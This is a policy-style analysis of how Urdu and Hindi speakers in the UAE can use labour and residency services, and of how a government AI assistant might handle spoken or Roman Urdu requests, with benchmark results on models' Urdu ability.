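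Article 66 is a better guide than the web page because it is law. On a plain reading, English is enough for a worker who understands it, but if a worker reads only Urdu, the employer must provide Urdu without waiting for a request. MoHRE's *Ministerial Decree No. (46) of 2022* (2022) requires employers to use the ministry's standard contract and to educate workers about their rights and duties under it, but does not specify a language for doing so.

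The nine languages do not cover every worker. A Pashto speaker who cannot read Urdu has no standard version to choose, and neither does someone who reads only Telugu or Kannada. Others may not read at all and would need someone to read the contract aloud. MoHRE accepts a fingerprint in place of a signature from workers at skill levels 4 and 5, which suggests that it expects some of them to have trouble writing.

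### The federal portal and U-Ask

The UAE Government's *Protection of workers' rights* links to a guide to workers' rights that the federal government's web portal offers in Bengali, Chinese, English, Hindi, Malayalam and Urdu. Each version is a fixed document, so workers can use it to learn that employers must pay wages on time, but not to check the status of their own applications.

The portal also hosts U-Ask, a chatbot that the government built with Microsoft and the consulting firm PwC Middle East. Khaleej Times reported that, at launch, U-Ask explained what each service required and linked to the application.

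U-Ask has gained languages since then. In July 2026 the UAE Government said it communicates in Arabic and English and can translate its responses into more than 30 languages. The description does not list those languages, but they very likely include Urdu and Hindi.

Taken literally, the description means a Pakistani resident can read an answer in Urdu but has to ask the question in Arabic or English. U-Ask's language model can probably handle questions in Urdu too, but the government has not promised that. U-Ask then directs the user to the relevant service, and a translated answer is little help if the form there is in Arabic.

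### MoHRE's call centre, app and certificates

Urdu has its strongest official position in MoHRE's call centre. According to MoHRE's *Effective Complaints System* (2026), the centre offers 22 languages, with Arabic, English and Urdu as the main ones. The others include Hindi, Malayalam, Nepali, Tamil, Punjabi, Bengali, Pashto, Filipino and Telugu.

On its contact page, MoHRE gives the number of languages as 20. Sinhala, Luganda, Tigrinya and Hebrew appear only on that page, while Persian, Turkish, Russian, Swahili and Balochi appear only in the longer list. The most likely explanation is that support for the less common languages depends on which staff the centre employs at the time. Support for Urdu is more secure, because the automated system that greets callers also uses it.

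MoHRE counted 1.9 million phone communications in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 350,000 by email, chat and WhatsApp. More than half of workers' complaints arrive by phone, although the ministry's app and website accept them too. MoHRE does not break these figures down by language, and people may prefer the phone for reasons other than language, but the figures suggest that a text-only assistant would miss many of the people who now contact the ministry.

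Workers can call a separate toll-free number for complaints and legal advice. Gulf News reported in October 2023 that the line worked in Arabic, English and Urdu. MoHRE also explains the complaint procedure in Hindi in its guide *How to file a labour complaint*, which refers readers to the same number, the website or the app. Hindi speakers can probably make the call in Hindi too, since spoken Hindi and Urdu are so close.

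MoHRE's largest multilingual programme is Tawjeeh, a compulsory orientation course on labour law and life in the UAE. MoHRE reports that more than 9 million workers completed it in 2025. The course is available in 17 languages, including Urdu, Hindi, Pashto and Tagalog, but not in Tamil, which is on the list of languages for contracts.

MoHRE's website, by contrast, appears in further languages only through Google Translate, and the ministry warns that it does not guarantee the accuracy of those translations. These translations may be good enough for reading about a service but are a poor basis for agreeing to the terms of a contract.

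One exception among the documents MoHRE issues is the "To Whom It May Concern" certificate, which domestic workers can get in multiple languages through the ministry's digital platforms, according to Al Hammadi in *UAE's MoHRE accelerates digital transformation with AI-driven work permit services*. Al Hammadi does not name the languages. The certificates show that a federal ministry can issue a document in a language other than Arabic or English, at least for a simple statement of facts.

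In December 2025, MoHRE announced that its call centre was also testing automated AI chat replies, trained on about 2,000 common questions (MoHRE, 2025). The announcement did not mention languages.

### Abu Dhabi's TAMM

The emirates' own governments advertise many more languages than the federal government does. Abu Dhabi's app, TAMM, has an AI assistant that answers questions and completes some services, which makes it one of the existing systems most similar to Mira. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026), which runs TAMM, reported that the app serves 3.8 million users "in 90-plus languages".

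The voice features cover far fewer languages. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) said that the translator and voice services in the new version, introduced in October 2025, worked in Arabic and English. It planned to offer live human agents by hologram in the same two languages. Apolitical's *TAMM*, a case study for public servants, also says that people can speak or type to the assistant in Arabic or English, but adds that the assistant's language models can understand and reply in more than 90 languages.

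These accounts are consistent if TAMM accepts typed messages in many languages and speech in two. The figure of 90 would then be the number of languages the underlying models can handle, not necessarily the number Abu Dhabi has tested in each service. The department also reports that AI resolves 95% of requests. That figure covers all users, so the rate for people who write in Urdu could be much lower without noticeably changing the overall rate.

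### Dubai's residency services

The General Directorate of Residency and Foreigners Affairs (GDRFA), which handles residency permits in Dubai, introduced an AI platform called Salama in February 2025. Individuals can log in with UAE Pass to renew or cancel a permit. A GDRFA official told Gulf News reporter Aghaddir Ali that Salama works in more than 40 languages (*Dubai launches ‘Salama’ AI platform to ease visa services*).

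GDRFA demonstrated Salama with a man renewing his daughter's permit. The system recognised him and showed the relatives he sponsored and how long each could still stay. He selected the renewal, and Salama processed it. He then paid, and the system emailed him the new permit. The official said each transaction takes 10 to 20 seconds.

Salama is the best evidence that a UAE authority can complete a residency transaction in many languages, but it is an easy case. The user picks a person and a duration from a short menu, and the authority already holds the data, so the system hardly needs to understand free-form speech. A translated menu does not help a resident explain that their employer cancelled their permit by mistake.

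Dubai relies on staff for harder cases, and the languages available depend on what those staff are authorised to do. Staff at GDRFA's call centre could handle Urdu, Hindi, Tagalog, Malayalam, Farsi and Russian as well as Arabic and English, according to Gulf News' *GDRFA Dubai launches new call centre service to help kids*. The same article describes a video call service in which GDRFA officers complete transactions, which was available only in Arabic and English.

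The video service received 52,212 calls in the first half of 2025, Kumar reported in *Dubai GDRFA processes 52,000 instant video calls for residency, passport services*, and about four in five concerned entry and residency permits. Unless GDRFA has added languages since the earlier article, an Urdu speaker can phone to ask about a problem but needs Arabic or English to have an officer fix it by video.

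### Typing centres

Typing centres fill much of this gap. Those that handle labour applications are often called Tasheel centres, and those that handle residency applications in Dubai are often called Amer centres. The labour centres, which MoHRE calls "business centres", are private firms whose staff have accounts on the ministry's systems, as MoHRE (2025) explained when it tightened the rules in November 2025. MoHRE had 152 accredited centres at about that time, with 73 in Dubai but only eight in Sharjah (Lacsina, *MoHRE unveils 152 accredited business service centres across UAE*).

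MoHRE's *Administrative Resolution No.38 of 2022* caps a centre's commission for labour services at 72 dirhams (about US$20) per service. The job offer, the contract and the permit application seem to count as separate services, so the commission for all three could reach 216 dirhams. Employers who use MoHRE's own website or app pay only the government fees.

Employers are supposed to bear these costs. The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No.21 of 2020* sets a fine of 5,000 dirhams per worker for making workers pay recruitment expenses. But residents pay for personal paperwork. Al-Yousef's *Emirates ID Typing Fees Dubai 2026* gives a typing fee of 30 to 70 dirhams for an Emirates ID, on top of the government's charge. That figure comes from a commercial directory and is only a rough guide.

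Customers could avoid most of these fees by applying online, but Bestaxca, a consultancy, says residents still want help in person when a form is in Arabic or when a mistake could delay a visa. The clerk often works as an interpreter, listening to the customer in one language and filling in the form in another. There are no official figures on how many clerks speak Urdu or Hindi, but a business that depends on walk-in customers has an obvious reason to hire people who do.

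Centres also arrange formal translations, which an official may require and a clerk's informal help cannot replace. Some documents must be in Arabic from the start. For example, GDRFA Dubai asks residents sponsoring a relative for a salary certificate in Arabic if they work for the government or in a free zone, according to its *What are the dependent relative residence stamping requirements?*.

A customer who cannot read the form cannot check what the clerk has typed. The 2025 rules address part of this risk by requiring centres to screen their staff and protect customers' data, and by making it a violation for them to give MoHRE incorrect information. The ministry's summary of the rules does not mention any duty to read the form back to customers in a language they understand.

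### What a resident can do in Urdu or Hindi

"Probably" in this table marks an inference. For U-Ask, TAMM and Salama, the agency advertises many languages without naming them. For a complaint in Hindi, the inference is based on the similarity of spoken Hindi and Urdu.

| Task | Urdu | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about labour rights | Yes | Yes |
| Ask MoHRE a question by phone | Yes, including the automated greeting | Yes, from staff |
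| Register a labour complaint by phone | Yes | Probably, from staff |
| Read a standard job offer or contract | Yes, but the Arabic text prevails | Yes, but the Arabic text prevails |
| Read an answer from U-Ask | Probably | Probably |
| Write to TAMM | Probably | Probably |
| Speak to TAMM | No, Arabic or English | No, Arabic or English |
| Renew a simple residency permit in Dubai | Probably, through Salama | Probably, through Salama |
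| Complete a Dubai residency transaction by video call | No, Arabic or English | No, Arabic or English |
| Provide a salary certificate to GDRFA | No, Arabic | No, Arabic |

The services a resident can use also depend on the emirate. A Pakistani driver in Dubai can probably renew his daughter's permit in Urdu through Salama. If he lived in Sharjah, he would have to use ICP, the federal authority, instead of Salama. Mira could make the most difference for people like him if it accepts the request in Urdu and lets him check the application in Urdu before submitting it.

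## Why does language matter for work permits, residency and passports?

An employer in the UAE applies for most of the documents that let a foreign employee live and work there, so it is mainly the employer who has to understand the application forms. The employee needs a language he understands to check and sign the terms of the job, follow his applications and complain when something goes wrong. If he misunderstands something at one of these points, he can lose money, a year of work or his right to stay. Passports are a separate matter because UAE authorities renew only Emirati ones.

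To see how the procedures fit together, suppose a private contracting firm in Dubai hires an electrician from Lahore who reads Urdu, a little English and no Arabic. The rules, fees and deadlines in this hypothetical case are real. The firm is on the "mainland", meaning outside the free zones, which are business districts that handle some of this paperwork themselves.

### Who applies at each step

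The table's rows up to the final contract follow the order in Dubai.ae's *Employment in Private Sector*. The last two rows cover what may happen later.

| Step | Who applies | What the electrician does himself |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer | The firm, on MoHRE's form | Reads and signs it |
| Work permit | The firm, to MoHRE | Supplies his documents |
| Entry permit | The firm, to GDRFA | Travels before it expires |
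| Medical test and biometrics | The firm usually arranges them | Attends in person |
| Residency permit and Emirates ID | The firm, to GDRFA and ICP | Checks that his details are right |
| Final contract | The firm, to MoHRE | Compares it with the offer |
| Renewal, every two years | The firm | Takes the medical test again |
| Change of employer | The new firm, to MoHRE | Ends the old job correctly and signs a new offer |

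The electrician starts none of these applications, and for the firm several of them are merging into one. The UAE Government's *Recruiting on the mainland* (May 2026) describes the Work Bundle, a platform where an employer enters the data once and makes a single payment for the employment and residency steps. This saves the firm time, but one typing error, such as a wrong date of birth, will probably spread to every document. The electrician is the person most likely to spot the error, if someone shows him the entry in a language he can read.

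### The job offer

The firm first prepares an offer on MoHRE's standard form. It needs a copy of the electrician's passport, which must be valid for more than six months, and proof that the person signing may act for the firm, according to Gulf Today's *Job offer must be consistent with the labour contract, UAE employers told* (2025). It must also state the basic salary, allowances and contract type. MoHRE provides the offer in Urdu, among other languages, and both sides sign it.

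The electrician signs this offer in Lahore and uses it to decide whether to move. The contract comes later, after he enters the UAE and passes a medical test, as Gulf News' *Secure UAE work permits from outside the country in four simple steps* explains. Because the contract has to match the offer, he can object if the firm tries to lower his wage after he arrives. He will have a much weaker case if he misread the wage in the offer. For example, he might think an offer of 2,500 dirhams a month is all basic salary, when 1,500 is basic salary and 1,000 is allowances. The difference matters when he leaves, because the labour law bases end-of-service pay on the basic salary alone.

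Clerical mistakes are easier to fix, provided somebody notices them. MoHRE (2026) announced in February that customers can now ask to amend a job offer after the ministry has issued it, if the data contain an error.

The electrician also has to be sure that the firm is bringing him in on the right kind of visa. The UAE Government's *Preparing to work* warns that working on a visit or tourist visa is illegal and that both employees and employers face fines. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reports a penalty of 100,000 to 1 million dirhams for employing someone on a visit visa. A recruit who cannot read what an agent has sent him may not know which kind of visa he holds. An assistant could tell him in one sentence of Urdu, but officials have promised Mira to citizens, residents and visitors, and the electrician, who is still in Lahore, is none of these.

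### The work permit

The firm then applies to MoHRE for a permit to recruit from abroad. MoHRE's *Issuance of a New Work Permit* describes this as a service for employers, and only the firm's authorised signatory may apply. The firm must have a free place in its quota, the number of workers the ministry allows it to hire. The application costs 50 dirhams, and the two-year permit costs another 250, 1,200 or 3,450 dirhams, depending on which of three categories the ministry has put the firm in. The firm must pay these fees, which exclude tax and collection charges. The ministry gives a completion time of two working days.

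The same page lists a photograph, a passport copy and the signed offer as the required documents. Workers from Pakistan, Afghanistan, Iraq and Iran must also provide both sides of a valid identity card from their home country. Whether a worker needs a school certificate depends on the job's skill level, from 1 to 9. An electrician's job would probably fall in levels 6 to 9, which require no certificate. If the firm registered the job at level 3 or 4, he would need a diploma, and he might have to get it authenticated by Pakistan's foreign ministry and then by the UAE embassy.

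Some of this list may already be out of date. On 8 November 2026, Rasheed reported in *UAE cuts paperwork for 13 types of work permits* that MoHRE had stopped asking for supporting documents for all 13 of its permit types, including the one for recruiting from abroad. A ministry can do without a document when another UAE agency already holds the data. It is less clear how this would work for a first-time recruit, whose Pakistani identity card is probably not in any UAE database. Two months earlier, الإمارات اليوم (Emarat Al Youm) listed the ministry's six steps for the overseas recruitment permit in *6 خطوات لإصدار تصريح عمل جديد للعامل من خارج الدولة* (2026), and they still included a check for missing documents. In the last step, the firm pays and attaches the offer that the worker has approved.

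If something is missing, the ministry notifies the firm, so the electrician may not learn that his identity card has expired or that the scan was unreadable until the firm tells him. If his papers are delayed, he could lose the place to someone else, because a firm may replace the worker named on a permit up to twice within six months of issue. The replacement may be of another nationality but must be of the same sex and do the same job.

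### Entry permit, medical test and residency permit

Once the work permit is approved, the firm applies to GDRFA, Dubai's residency authority, for an entry permit. GDRFA Dubai's *Visa Issuance for Foreigners linked with Job Contract* lists a fee of 200 dirhams plus 5% tax and a processing time of 48 hours. If the electrician were already in Dubai on a visit visa, the firm would have to change his status instead, which costs about 520 dirhams more.

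Official pages differ on how long he then has to complete his residency. GDRFA allows 60 days from the date of entry. The UAE Government's *Getting a work and residency permit*, an older guide, also gives 60 days and makes the sponsoring company responsible for arranging the medical test, the Emirates ID and the residency permit in that time. The government's *Preparing to work*, dated October 2025, gives only one month and puts the entry permit's expiry at two months after issue. GDRFA's figure is the better guide in Dubai because GDRFA issues the permit, but the electrician would be safer planning for one month.

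The medical test and the Emirates ID biometrics are the two steps he must do in person. According to Emirates Health Services' *Examination of medical fitness for residency visa*, the test at federal centres costs employees 260 dirhams plus the centre's own charge, and applicants get the result by email and text message within 24 hours. Dubai has its own health authority, so the fee there may differ. A doctor may also need to question him about his health, and a poor translation could lead to medical harm.

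The firm then applies for the residency permit, which lasts two years. GDRFA Dubai's *Issuing residence permits for the private sector* lists a photograph, the medical result and a copy of the passport, not the original. The UAE Government counts keeping one's own passport among an employee's important rights. If a supervisor tells the electrician that "immigration" has to keep his passport, he needs a source in his own language that corrects this.

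Delay at this stage can lead to fines. The UAE Cabinet's *Annex to Cabinet Resolution No. (89) of 2022* (2022) sets a fine of 50 dirhams a day for a foreigner who stays beyond the time allowed after an entry or residency permit expires or is cancelled, so forty days would cost 2,000 dirhams. Because the violation depends on the foreigner's own stay, a firm's slow application can leave its employee in violation. The authorities can waive these fines on humanitarian grounds, according to Gulf News' *UAE overstay visa fines*, but the process is thorough and approval is at their discretion. To make a convincing request, the electrician would have to explain in detail what happened and who was at fault.

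### Renewal

Two years later, the firm must renew both the work permit and the residency permit. GDRFA Dubai's *Renewing a residence permit for the private sector* again requires a passport copy, a photograph and a medical examination. According to Emirates 24/7's *UAE residence visa renewal guide*, the employment contract must also still be active, and anyone can check a residency permit's expiry date on GDRFA's website or through ICP's website and app.

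The electrician should make that check because different authorities handle the two permits, and the consequences of lateness differ. If the firm renews the work permit late, it pays the fine. Husain, in *UAE Labour Law*, reported that MoHRE gave companies 60 days to renew and then charged 200 dirhams a month. If the residency permit lapses, the electrician has a grace period, which Gulf News puts at 30 days to six months depending on the type of visa. After that, the fine is 50 dirhams a day.

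A third deadline applies to renewing the Emirates ID, and a cardholder who does not start in time pays 20 dirhams a day, up to 1,000 dirhams. The Cabinet set the same fine for failing to report a change in personal data within 30 days. Residents can request an exemption from the card's late fees through a service on ICP's *Issue entry permit* page, but only if they know it exists.

### Emirati and foreign passports

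Al Bayan described passport renewal through Mira as a service for citizens. The electrician has to renew his passport through Pakistan's embassy in Abu Dhabi or its consulate in Dubai. He can already do that in Urdu, and Mira will not change how long it takes.

His new passport details still have to reach the UAE's records. Most of the applications described above require a passport with at least six months' validity, so an old one can block a residency renewal. In Jafza, a large free zone in Dubai, employees whose passports have expired or have less than six months left do not appear in the renewal system until the company enters the new passport details through a separate online service, according to Jafza's *Renew employees residence permit*. The electrician's mainland firm would use other systems, but his renewal would also depend on updated passport details.

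Mira could help him without renewing anything. It could warn him in Urdu, eight or nine months ahead, that his passport will soon have too little validity left for a residency renewal, and tell him to go to the consulate. It could then take the new passport number and pass it to each agency that needs it. Officials have not described such a service. It would need only dates that the UAE government already holds, and it would spare people an easily avoidable delay.

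### Changing employer

If the electrician finds a better job with another Dubai firm, the new employer applies for a transfer permit under a separate version of MoHRE's *Issuance of a New Work Permit* and attaches his signed offer. Gulf Today's list of documents for the new offer includes proof, less than 90 days old, that the previous permit has ended.

Whether a worker may change jobs depends on how he left the previous one. In May 2026 الإمارات اليوم reported MoHRE's explanation of the rules. A worker can transfer when his contract has run its full term or both sides have agreed to end it. He cannot get a new permit for one year if he left during probation without the required notice, or if the ministry upholds a complaint that he stopped coming to work. After a job ends, he has a grace period in which to find another job or leave the country.

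The one-year bar is the heaviest penalty in the electrician's case, and a misunderstanding could trigger it. He might ask a foreman in basic English for two weeks at home, hear "no problem" and fly to Lahore, while the office records him as absent. Employers can file an absence complaint by phone as well as online, according to MoHRE's February announcement. To defend himself, he would have to learn of the complaint in time. He could then find out what it accuses him of and give his side in Urdu through the ministry's call centre. A prompt message in Urdu telling him about the complaint would probably help him more than assistance with any form.

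### How many people use these services

UAE Government counts more than 6,000 federal and local digital services, 1,913 of them federal. Its 2022 usage figures for the nine most popular show how much of the government's business is paperwork for work permits, residency and passports.

| Service | Uses in 2022 | Work or immigration? |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a new work permit | 5.41 million | Yes |
| Issue an entry permit | 4.88 million | Yes |
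| Pay electricity and water bills | 3.45 million | No |
| Pay traffic fines | 2.51 million | No |
| Renew a residency permit | 2.40 million | Yes |
| Issue a residency permit | 2.05 million | Yes |
| Book a medical appointment | 1.89 million | No |
| Issue or renew a work contract | 1.29 million | Yes |
| Cancel a residency permit | 1.27 million | Yes |

Six of the nine services concern work or immigration, and they account for 17.3 million of the 25.2 million uses, or 69%. This percentage covers only these nine services, not all government services. Passport renewal is not among the nine.

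The figures cannot be numbers of people. About 9 million foreigners lived in the UAE in 2022, and the ministry is unlikely to have issued new work permits to 60% of them in one year, since permits last two years. Most new foreign workers also need a residency permit, but the service that issues those was used only 2.05 million times. The government may have counted each stage of an application, or each attempt, as a use. Entry permits also include those for tourists. The ranking is more reliable than the totals, and it suggests that employers and their agents are among the heaviest users of government services, because they file most of these applications.

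More recent MoHRE figures, reported by Rasheed (2026) in *UAE labour market*, show that about 13 million of the ministry's transactions went through without human intervention between the start of 2025 and 10 December. These figures cover transactions of every kind, so they do not show whether the number of work permits has risen or fallen since 2022.

### What MoHRE has already automated

AI now does much of the checking of work permit applications that officials used to do. In October 2025, MoHRE (2025) introduced an AI system called "Eye" at GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai. Eye checks whether the photographs, passports and academic certificates in work permit applications are accurate and genuine, and staff step in only in exceptional cases.

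The ministry published results in February 2026, apparently for the same system. Reviewing an application used to take 10 minutes and entering the data took three, but each now takes less than a minute. MoHRE says the system has completed more than 11 million transactions automatically. The system was introduced only four months earlier, so that total may include work from before the public launch. Firms also receive their quotas immediately instead of waiting up to 10 days, and the ministry issued about 900,000 quotas this way between February and October 2025. It also cut the form for new work permits from 72 boxes to 37.

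Al Hammadi goes further and describes AI systems that issue, amend and cancel permits in real time with no human involvement. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's service page for overseas recruits, which gives a processing time of two working days. Perhaps only the simpler permits are instant, or the page is out of date.

These systems speed up the firm's part of the process but do little to help the electrician with his. Eye could probably catch a blurred passport scan or a forged diploma, but it cannot detect that he thought 2,500 dirhams was his basic salary. Faster processing also leaves him less time to notice a mistake, particularly in a cancellation, which MoHRE has reduced to a single procedure with "zero steps". The ministry's announcement does not explain how the worker confirms that he has agreed to the cancellation.

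Another system may affect whether a worker gets a permit in the first place. ICP and MoHRE planned to start using AI in May 2026 to evaluate work permit applications by skills, education and experience, according to Fast Company Middle East's *UAE introduces data-driven AI system to improve work permit approvals*. If an electrician learned the trade from an uncle and has no certificate, his chances could depend on how well someone else describes his experience in Arabic or English.

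The labour minister's remarks at Mira's launch were also about helping employers. If Mira only helps employers, an Urdu version will be most useful to Pakistani shopkeepers and contractors who hire people. Mira would help the electrician too if it let him see the applications his employer has made in his name. He could then ask in Urdu whether he is still legally employed and when his residency runs out.

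To answer him, Mira would need records from MoHRE, ICP and GDRFA. GDRFA Dubai operates locally, so the Cabinet's order to connect federal services may not cover it. Officials have not said whether the residency services due in March 2027 include permits issued in Dubai.

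## How can an AI assistant act on a request made in Urdu, and where can it go wrong?

An AI assistant that acts on a spoken Urdu request has to transcribe it, work out what the speaker wants, find the rule that applies, fill in an application and send it to the right agency. The best current AI models read Urdu well, so the language should seldom cause errors in the middle steps. Speech recognition, names and the final confirmation are probably weaker points. Small error rates at each step can also add up to a noticeable share of failed requests.

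### Mira's models and suppliers

The government does not appear to have disclosed which AI model Mira uses, who supplies it or how it handles different languages. It has named suppliers only for FedAI, the federal platform for agentic AI.

Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the crown prince of Dubai, announced FedAI's first 17 partners in a post on X, and Al Bayan listed them on 27 November. They are the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and its affiliates Inception42, Presight and Core42; the telecoms companies Etisalat (e&) and du; Microsoft, AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM and Cohere; and Moro Hub, SAAL, Open Innovation, Arabic.AI and EDC. Officials have not said whether Mira will run on FedAI, so these companies will not necessarily supply Mira.

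If Mira uses FedAI, the platform's rules could affect how well it handles Urdu. According to Al Bayan, FedAI lets agencies choose among approved models and suppliers, so Urdu might work well in one agency's service and badly in another's. The government also wants at least 90% of its agentic AI systems to run inside secure government infrastructure, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). To protect data, FedAI will host open models, which an organisation can download and run on its own computers. In the tests described below, the best open model did worse in Urdu than the best closed one. The government may not have to choose between protecting data and handling Urdu well, because some suppliers will install closed models in a customer's own data centre.

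Arabic.AI builds "Arabic-first" technology, including its own language models, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026). Such a model would suit Arabic forms and laws, but Urdu requests might need to be translated first.

Mira's design is not public, so the steps below describe how such systems generally work. Mira may combine or reorder them.

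### A spoken request, step by step

Suppose a Pakistani driver in Sharjah sponsors his daughter's residency permit. He logs in and tells the assistant, *Meri beti ka iqama khatam ho raha hai, renew karwa dein* ("My daughter's residency permit is running out, please get it renewed").

1. **Speech recognition.** Software turns the sound into text. *Meri beti* ("my daughter") and *mere bete* ("my son", in the form this sentence needs) differ only in two vowels, so background noise could change which child the request is about.
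2. **Language detection.** The system decides which language it is dealing with. The driver's grammar is Urdu, but *iqama* comes from Arabic and *renew* from English, and a Hindi speaker in the Gulf might say exactly the same sentence. A wrong guess could produce a reply in Devanagari, which he may not be able to read.
3. **Working out the request.** The model matches the sentence to a service, in this case renewing a sponsored relative's permit. It also has to distinguish "renew it" from "tell me how to renew it", because only the first asks for an application.
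4. **Finding the rule.** The system searches official texts, most of them in Arabic or English, for the conditions, documents and fee. For a driver in Sharjah, it has to return ICP's rules and not those of Dubai's residency authority.
5. **Filling the fields.** The system copies the permit number, passport number and dates from government records and asks the driver only for what is missing.
6. **Preparing the tool call.** The model writes a structured instruction that names an operation, such as "renew residency permit", and supplies the permit number and the length of the renewal. Ordinary software checks the format before passing it to ICP's system.
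7. **Confirming in Urdu.** The assistant tells the driver whose permit it is about to renew, for how long and at what cost. He agrees and pays, and the system sends the tool call.

Some systems send the tool call first and report the result afterwards. That is fine for looking up an expiry date but a poor idea for an application that costs money or changes someone's legal status.

The fields and the tool call should look the same whether the driver speaks Urdu or English. But if the system has mistaken his daughter for his son, it can fill in every field correctly and submit a valid application for the wrong child.

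### Current models and written Urdu

The broadest test of written Urdu is *UrduMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. It evaluated 30 language models on 26,389 multiple-choice questions in 26 subjects. Its questions come from Pakistani school examinations and exam-preparation websites, which avoids the stilted wording of questions translated from English. The examination papers came without answers, so two people answered each of their questions and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed.

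Each question had four options, so guessing would give about 25%. These are some of the scores when the researchers also wrote the instructions in Urdu:

| Model | All questions | Science and mathematics | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90% | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 97% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 96% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | 81% | 97% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 76% | 94% | 63% |
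| Llama 3.1 8B (open, small) | 44% | 46% | 38% |
| Qalb 1.0 8B (open, small, adapted for Urdu) | 32% | 31% | 31% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each answered more than 97% of the science questions correctly in Urdu, so their scores on the same questions in English could be at most three points higher. These results are the best test of the older view that AI models are much worse in Urdu than in English. The study dates from June 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

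The older view came partly from tests of small models. *UrduBench* (Shafique, Mehboob and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models with up to about 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size) on Urdu versions of four English tests. The best, Google's Gemma 3 12B, averaged 59%. It solved 81% of the school arithmetic problems when told to work step by step, while Llama 3.2 3B solved 40%. Many small models therefore still have a large weakness in Urdu, but the leading models no longer do, at least on school subjects.

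A model's Urdu ability depends on more than its size. Google's Gemma 3 4B averaged 45% in Shafique and colleagues' tests, while IBM's Granite 3.3 8B, twice as large, averaged 26%. Google and IBM are both FedAI partners and also offer larger models, so the partner list gives little indication of how good Mira's Urdu will be. Models adapted for Urdu can also score poorly. Two small ones, Qalb and Alif, both scored below 35% in UrduMMLU.

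The lower humanities scores matter less for permit requests. The questions cover subjects such as Urdu literature, grammar and Islamic studies, and a model that cannot identify a poet may still follow a request about a residency permit. Tabassum and colleagues could not tell whether the scores were lower because of gaps in the models' training, harder questions or mistakes in the answer key.

A bigger limitation for judging Mira is that the questions are short, averaging under 50 characters, and come with four answers to choose from. A resident explaining that an employer has cancelled a permit by mistake might need several hundred characters, and would not supply a list of possible answers. The paper also compares some models on a translated benchmark with longer questions. In mathematics, Gemma 4 31B scored 94% on the short questions and 68% on the longer ones, while a Qwen model that wrote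 out its reasoning first scored 97% on both. Because the two sets contain different questions, this is only weak evidence that much of the difficulty was in the mathematics rather than the Urdu.

### Translating first or working in Urdu throughout

A developer can build an Urdu assistant in two main ways. One is to translate the driver's words into English or Arabic, handle the request in that language and translate the reply back into Urdu. The other is to give his original words to a multilingual model that handles the whole conversation.

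Translating first has practical advantages. The government could use its strongest Arabic model for every user and test the main system in one language. It could add Bengali or Nepali by adding a translator, and officials could read the record of any conversation. But translating the request and the reply adds two steps, and the rest of the system cannot use anything lost in translating the request.

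The Urdu word *kal* can mean either "yesterday" or "tomorrow". The verb normally shows which is meant, but people leave verbs out of text messages. An English translation of *iqama kal khatam* ("permit finished *kal*") has to use one or the other, so it may be wrong about whether the permit has already expired. A model that works from the original Urdu can check the date in the records or ask the user.

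Translating from English into Urdu also requires context. To build UrduBench, Shafique and colleagues put each English question through four translation systems, had GPT-5.1 choose or combine the results, and then had native Urdu speakers review them. They found that translating a question separately from its answers often broke the connection between them. One question began "The sun is responsible for", and the isolated translations turned the possible answers into complete sentences that no longer finished it. Form labels can cause the same problem. "Status" might mean marital status or immigration status, and a translator given only the label has to guess.

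A leading model can now apparently understand most written Urdu requests without translating them into English first. Tabassum and colleagues also tested models on Urdu questions with instructions in either English or Urdu. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score differed by 0.2 points between the two, and most models that kept to the required answer format differed by less than one point. GPT-5.4 scored 3.4 points higher with Urdu instructions.

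Developers could therefore write Mira's internal instructions in English, give the model the driver's original Urdu and store an Arabic translation for officials. This would keep most of the advantages of translation without making the whole request depend on it. If hosting rules lead the government to choose a small model with poor Urdu, running requests through a good translator first might still be better.

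### Speech recognition

Scores on typed exam questions do not show how well a system handles speech. Developers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript divided by the number of words the person said.

The driver's sentence has eleven words. If the software turns *meri beti* (my daughter) into *mere bete* (my son), it makes two errors, for a word error rate of 18%. If it drops *ho* and *hai*, two words that belong to the verb, the rate is also 18%, but the request is still clear. Two systems with the same word error rate could therefore differ greatly in how often they renew the right permit. A more useful test would count how often the system gets the person, the service, the dates and the numbers right.

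Numbers need care in Urdu because the words up to 100 are irregular and some sound alike. *Pachees* is 25 and *pachaas* is 50, while *saat* is 7 and *saath* is 60. An assistant can reduce the risk of mistakes by taking dates from government records where possible. The driver doesn't need to say when his daughter's permit expires, because the authority already has the date, but he still has to say how long he wants to renew it for if he has a choice.

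Test recordings should resemble the speech of the people who will use the service. Most Pakistanis learned Urdu as a second language, so a system that does well with a newsreader may do worse with a native Pashto speaker on a cheap phone beside a road. The government would have to measure the difference on its own system.

Some newer AI models process speech without a separate transcription step. They can use tone and pauses that a transcript loses, but they should still produce a transcript so that the user or an official can see what went wrong.

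An assistant can also mispronounce Urdu when it reads an answer aloud. Urdu spelling usually leaves out short vowels, so اس can be *is* ("this") or *us* ("that"). Speech software has to work out the right word from the rest of the sentence, and it may mispronounce a name if the context doesn't indicate the vowels.

### Roman Urdu and mixed sentences

Many people type Urdu in Latin letters, and this Roman Urdu has no fixed spelling. The word for "not" may appear as *nahin*, *nahi*, *nai* or *nhi*. *Cancel nhi karna* means "don't cancel", but a system that ignored *nhi* as a typing error would cancel.

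Urdu typed in Latin letters also loses distinctions that the Urdu script makes. Urdu has two letters that people type as *t*, so *saath* can be either "with" (ساتھ) or "sixty" (ساٹھ). Someone typing quickly might also shorten *saath* to *sath*, which is easily confused with *saat*, "seven". The meaning is usually clear from context, but a short message about a deadline may not give enough context.

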